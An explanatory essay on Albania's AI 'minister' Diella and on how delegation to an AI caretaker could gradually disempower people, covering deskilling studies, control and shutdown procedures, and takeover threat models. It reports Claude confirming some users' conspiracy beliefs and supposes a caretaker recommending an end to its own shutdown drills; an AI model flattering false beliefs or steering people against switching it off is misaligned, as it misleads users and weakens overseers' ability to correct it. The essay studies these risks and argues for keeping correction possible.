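Albania has tried giving an AI system a government title. It launched Diella as a chatbot in January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister that would oversee all public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys goods and services. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports the promise that Diella would be immune to bribes and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

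The appointment transferred very little legal authority. The presidential decree of 15 September 2025 made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, according to Top Channel's *Ministrja Diella mbetet pjesë e qeverisë, Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën e opozitës* (2026). Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament still asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that the government had created a new structure with powers that had no basis in law.

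The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court found that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. The court also found that the disputed provisions had no independent legal effect to review, and that the case did not concern any particular office-holder whose appointment it could examine. Diella thus kept the title largely because it carried no power. Rama had taken much the same position at the United Nations two weeks earlier. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports him saying that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that behind every public decision there must be a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account.

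It is hard to tell whether Diella has reduced corruption. Alfapress, summarising a New York Times report, explains that nobody can measure the effect because the system was meant to prevent corruption, not detect it. The same article cites experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026), which still described evaluating tenders as something Diella would eventually help with.

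Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the authorities took measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director. BTA, Bulgaria's news agency, describes an online joke that police had arrested Diella for corruption, with a picture of them carrying away a monitor showing its face. Even if Diella had been awarding the contracts, the prosecutors would have had to look for the people who ran it.

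## Dependence and the loss of human agency

The appeals, elections and time limits that might restrain a caretaker AI work only as long as people know how to use them. A judge who hears an appeal about a disability claim has to know how to assess such claims. If the caretaker has assessed every claim for thirty years, she may never have done it herself, and the officials who could have taught her may be dead. People would have lost the skill because the caretaker did the work so well that they stopped practising it.

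Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence the institutions and decisions that shape their lives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of getting that influence back. By this test, a country that lets a caretaker make all its decisions isn't permanently disempowered if it could return to elected ministers within a month.

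### From delegation to dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI trying to seize power. It observes that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. People exert some influence deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the rest just by being needed. This second kind is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. For example, a government that depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content, whatever it thinks of them.

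Applied to a caretaker that runs a country's supply of medicines, the argument has four steps:

1. People delegate. The caretaker orders medicines better than the health ministry's staff, so the ministry lets it. A country that refuses has emptier pharmacies than its neighbours.
2. Skills and institutions decay. Experienced buyers retire, and students don't train for work that a machine will do. The ministry closes the office that checked the orders, because it hardly ever found a mistake.
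3. People lose their leverage. Machines pack and deliver the medicines, so drivers gain nothing by stopping work, as Chile's truck owners did in 1972. If the government lives on taxes from AI-run companies, it doesn't need the drivers' taxes either.
4. The signals disappear. Complaints, strikes and lost elections used to tell officials that something was wrong and make it costly to ignore. Once officials can safely ignore them, people stop bothering to complain.

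For the third step, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments are funded by income such as oil revenue. These governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and people who pay little tax participate less in politics. This is only a tendency. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, probably because its parliament and courts were strong before the oil came. The example suggests that a country should strengthen its institutions before it delegates to a caretaker.

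Some remedies replace one form of dependence with another. If AI takes most jobs, the state could pay everyone an income. This would protect people from poverty, but it would leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

All four steps can happen without a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its builders intended), as long as the AI is good at its work and people follow their ordinary incentives. In the worst outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford food. That outcome does require a harmful goal, but the goal could belong to the businesses or to competing states, with each AI doing just what its owner asked. A caretaker that cared about people and had authority over those businesses would step in, so this part of the argument doesn't apply well to a benevolent caretaker. But people's welfare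 would then depend on the caretaker never being seriously wrong, because they could no longer correct it.

### Policy myopia

Governments tend to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, invisible risks. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that advanced AI would make this worse by selecting whatever news holds people's attention. Money and skilled staff would go to the latest emergency, and offices that plan for the long term would lose their analysts. Human deliberation would look slow, so officials would hand over more decisions to AI. Eventually, no institution would be able to revise the goals people had given the AI decades earlier.

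Sahoo also warns that a formal right to object can backfire. If people see that a register records every objection, they may trust the system more and delegate more to it, even though hardly any objections succeed. The appeal courts that might oversee a caretaker could have the same effect, and the obvious precaution is to publish how often appeals change a decision.

Sahoo's mathematical model is much weaker. In it, a country's capacity to contest AI decisions shrinks by 8 per cent a year if AI makes all the decisions, and by another 9 per cent if nobody uses the capacity. If both happen, about 16 per cent remains after ten years. Sahoo reports that ordinary safeguards delay the point of no return from about 18 years to 25 but don't prevent it. However, nothing in the equation can make capacity grow, so a ministry that hired and trained a hundred analysts would be no better off. Sahoo assumes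 that recovery is impossible instead of showing it. The supporting budget figures can't be right either. Sahoo puts American federal spending on prevention in 2007 at 150 billion dollars and also at about 86 per cent of all federal spending, which was well over 2 trillion dollars that year.

A capable caretaker would not need to chase attention, and it could do the long-term planning itself. By Sahoo's argument, though, there is still a risk that nobody would pay people to prepare for the caretaker's own failure, because that failure would never be an immediate emergency.

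### Resistance and the state of institutions today

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment count only the feedback that speeds it up and leave out the people who notice it, organise and reverse it. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone set off major social conflict before the AI arrives.

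Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies which profit from AI will use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so people can't rely on either for protection from those companies. Jedlička is still right that this doesn't make defeat inevitable. His objection is strongest where people lose their jobs to AI, since they have a grievance and often still have some leverage. It is weaker against an AI caretaker that keeps everyone healthy and prosperous, because fewer people would want to resist until something went wrong, and by then they might no longer be able to.

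Both the argument and Sahoo's extension also assume that institutions work tolerably well today. In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions in the United States, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that a majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If that is right, Americans have less influence to lose than the argument supposes, and are less able to stop the process. Researchers would also need to measure people's influence before a caretaker arrives, or they would blame the caretaker for earlier losses.

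### Measurements of lost skill

The best-known evidence for the second step comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 examinations they did without the AI. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so a change in the kind of patient could explain some or all of the fall.

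A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
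| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Afterwards, they were no better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian measure excludes small growths, which an inattentive doctor is most likely to miss, and the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23 per cent. Together, the studies don't establish whether AI makes doctors worse at this task.

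Randomised experiments give clearer results over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in total. In the second, some participants could ask an AI for help with eleven fraction problems. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used the AI version solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone throughout. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent. The gap was bigger in the first experiment, at 57 against 74 per cent, but the rules for excluding weak participants probably inflated it, because those with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

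How people use the AI seems to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this gap could reflect differences between the people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial that avoids this problem. About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary AI tutor, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or with neither. The ordinary tutor lowered later exam scores by 17 per cent, while the hint version caused no detectable loss.

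Other results are mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which 52 software developers who learned with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it. Fan also describes a trial in which 968 people practised comforting others, received criticism from an AI, and improved substantially. An AI can evidently build skills when the person does the work and the AI comments on it. But a caretaker meant mainly to get medicines delivered or claims decided would usually do the work itself.

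*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that participants asked for more AI help when it was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone. An AI caretaker's help would presumably be free, so people might ask for even more of it.

### Reliance in everyday conversations

Experiments with fractions can't show whether people hand over decisions that matter to them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Another Claude model rated each conversation's potential to cause any of these. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were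 within one severity level of a human's.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, which would be 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' belief that they were victims of an elaborate conspiracy. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018 per cent, users had typically sent a message that the AI wrote and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

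In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. So did conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief, while those that ended in regret received less. This matters for the fourth step because a caretaker that judged its work by people's approval would get good ratings from the people it had misled, as long as they never found out.

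Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so their interests at least differ. The main weakness is that they examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether anybody became more dependent over time or what people did afterward. Among conversations that users rated, the rate of disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed too.

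### From individuals to a whole society

These findings provide little evidence about whether a society could correct its caretaker. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. A fleet is safe if one officer on each ship can still use the stars. Similarly, a society doesn't need everyone to keep a skill, as long as enough people do and the others can find them.

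A society can also lose a skill that no individual has lost. Suppose 1,000 doctors of evenly spread ages can work without AI, and each has a 30-year career. About 33 retire each year, so if hospitals stop training newcomers to work unaided, no doctors with the skill will be left after 30 years. A study that followed experienced doctors, as the Polish one did, would never detect this loss. Fan regards education as the main way societies have recovered from earlier technological change, so it is more important to measure the training of newcomers than the decline of experts.

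Fan concludes that no existing study supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. The experiments are small, and the records of millions of conversations cover only what people produced with AI, so they don't show what people can do without it. Even a perfect measurement of skills would leave out the third step, because a country full of excellent doctors and drivers would still have no leverage over a caretaker that didn't need them.

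### Living well without power

Losing power does not always ruin people's lives. The British House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, and many aristocratic families stayed rich. The Russian nobility lost its estates after 1917, and many nobles were killed. In both countries the outcome depended on how the new rulers treated them. A benevolent AI caretaker would presumably treat people at least as well as Britain treated its lords. But the lords lost power to other humans, who needed the same laws and courts that protected the lords. If humanity gave up its power to an AI caretaker, no human group would hold it.

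Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. People suffer domination if an AI has illegitimate power over them, incapacitation if they can't build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement if humanity no longer shapes the course of civilisation. He writes about AI systems that don't care whether humans flourish, and mostly sets aside how bad each kind would be. A defender of the caretaker could use his distinction to argue that incapacitation is what ruins lives, and that a good caretaker would prevent it. On this view, an ordinary person would lose little through disenfranchisement, since her single vote has almost never decided anything. But votes remove bad governments only in large numbers, so people who each gave up very little would together give up their means of correcting bad government.

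People might even gain agency. A mother who spends twelve hours a day nursing a disabled son could study or start a business if the caretaker provided good nurses. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do, and 36.9 per cent described work that had previously been beyond their reach. These developers were reporting on themselves, worked for a company that sells AI, and were using a tool they directed. Still, people could gain control of their own days while losing control of their country, as the mother would if she had time for the town council but its decisions no longer mattered.

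Kulveit and colleagues think that humanity's losing the ability to direct civilisation's resources would be enormously bad even if living standards never fell. Someone who cares only about welfare may disagree but still has a reason to want the caretaker to be correctable. Suppose welfare is 80 under human government and 100 under the caretaker, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the caretaker makes a serious mistake that cuts welfare to 20. If nobody can correct the mistake, expected welfare falls below 80 within 15 years. If people can correct each mistake in a year, and staying able to do so lowers welfare by 5 points every year, welfare averages about 93 in the long run.

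Two things could change that conclusion. The average would be about 68, worse than human government, if each correction took 25 years, which is roughly how long China kept its one-child policy after fertility fell below replacement level. And if the yearly chance of a serious mistake were only one in a thousand, the precautions would take about 65 years to make up for the 5 points they sacrifice. People who trust the caretaker will therefore think the precautions are a waste, and they may seem to be right for most of their lives.

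### Keeping correction possible

A country could keep its skills by making people practise without AI. If inexperienced doctors performed 10,000 colonoscopies a year with AI and the health service required them to do one in ten without it, they would miss polyps in about 76 more patients a year, at the Norwegian detection rates. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so practising without it would do their patients little harm. Doctors could also examine the bowel first and then switch on the AI for a second look, which would take longer but avoid the missed polyps. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* suggests that AI systems should prompt users to try first, delay their help or give partial hints. Users may resent this, since 61 per cent of the people who had AI in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues said they had mainly used it to get answers.

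The country might also switch the caretaker off at regular intervals to test whether a whole health service could manage alone, which practice by individuals would not show. If the caretaker prevents 5,200 deaths a year, about 100 more people would die in a week without it. If the country instead switched it off in one of 52 equal districts each week, about as many would die over the year, but only a few in any one week. Districts would find this easier than a real failure, because the caretaker would still be working in neighbouring districts and could send help. A caretaker that counted the deaths would have a strong reason to recommend ending the exercise, and the main evidence for ending it would be the caretaker's own estimate of how likely it was to fail.

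People also need a procedure for taking control back, with named officials, separate computers and copies of the records that the caretaker can't alter. The main drawback is the security risk, because anyone who can stop the caretaker can also threaten to. If any one of five officials could stop it alone, and each had a 1 per cent chance of abusing the power in a given year, the yearly chance of abuse would be almost 5 per cent. If three of them had to agree, it would fall to about one in 100,000. If each had an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real emergency, at least three would do so 94 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the five judge independently. If they all got their information from the caretaker, they could all miss the same mistake, so the country would have to pay for inspectors and statisticians who collected their own information.

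Sahoo proposes constitutional protection for the budgets of offices like these, so that governments can't divert the money in a crisis. He also wants to reserve some major decisions for people, because he thinks a society loses the ability to deliberate if it doesn't use it. He accepts that both measures are wasteful. An inspectorate with little to do would keep its funding during an epidemic, and people would make some decisions worse than the caretaker would have. The reserved decisions would have to be important, because a parliament would get little useful practice from deciding only minor matters, such as the names of bridges.

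None of this restores the leverage that people had when the state needed them. A country could keep some of that leverage by requiring human police officers, who can refuse an order, or by paying for public services only from taxes on people's earnings. Such rules give up much of what the caretaker offers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more reason companies have to evade it, and that countries that accept the loss may fall behind those that don't. They therefore think such restrictions would mostly delay the loss of leverage unless countries agreed on them. A single worldwide caretaker would end that competition, but then no neighbouring country would have kept the skills and be able to send people to help.
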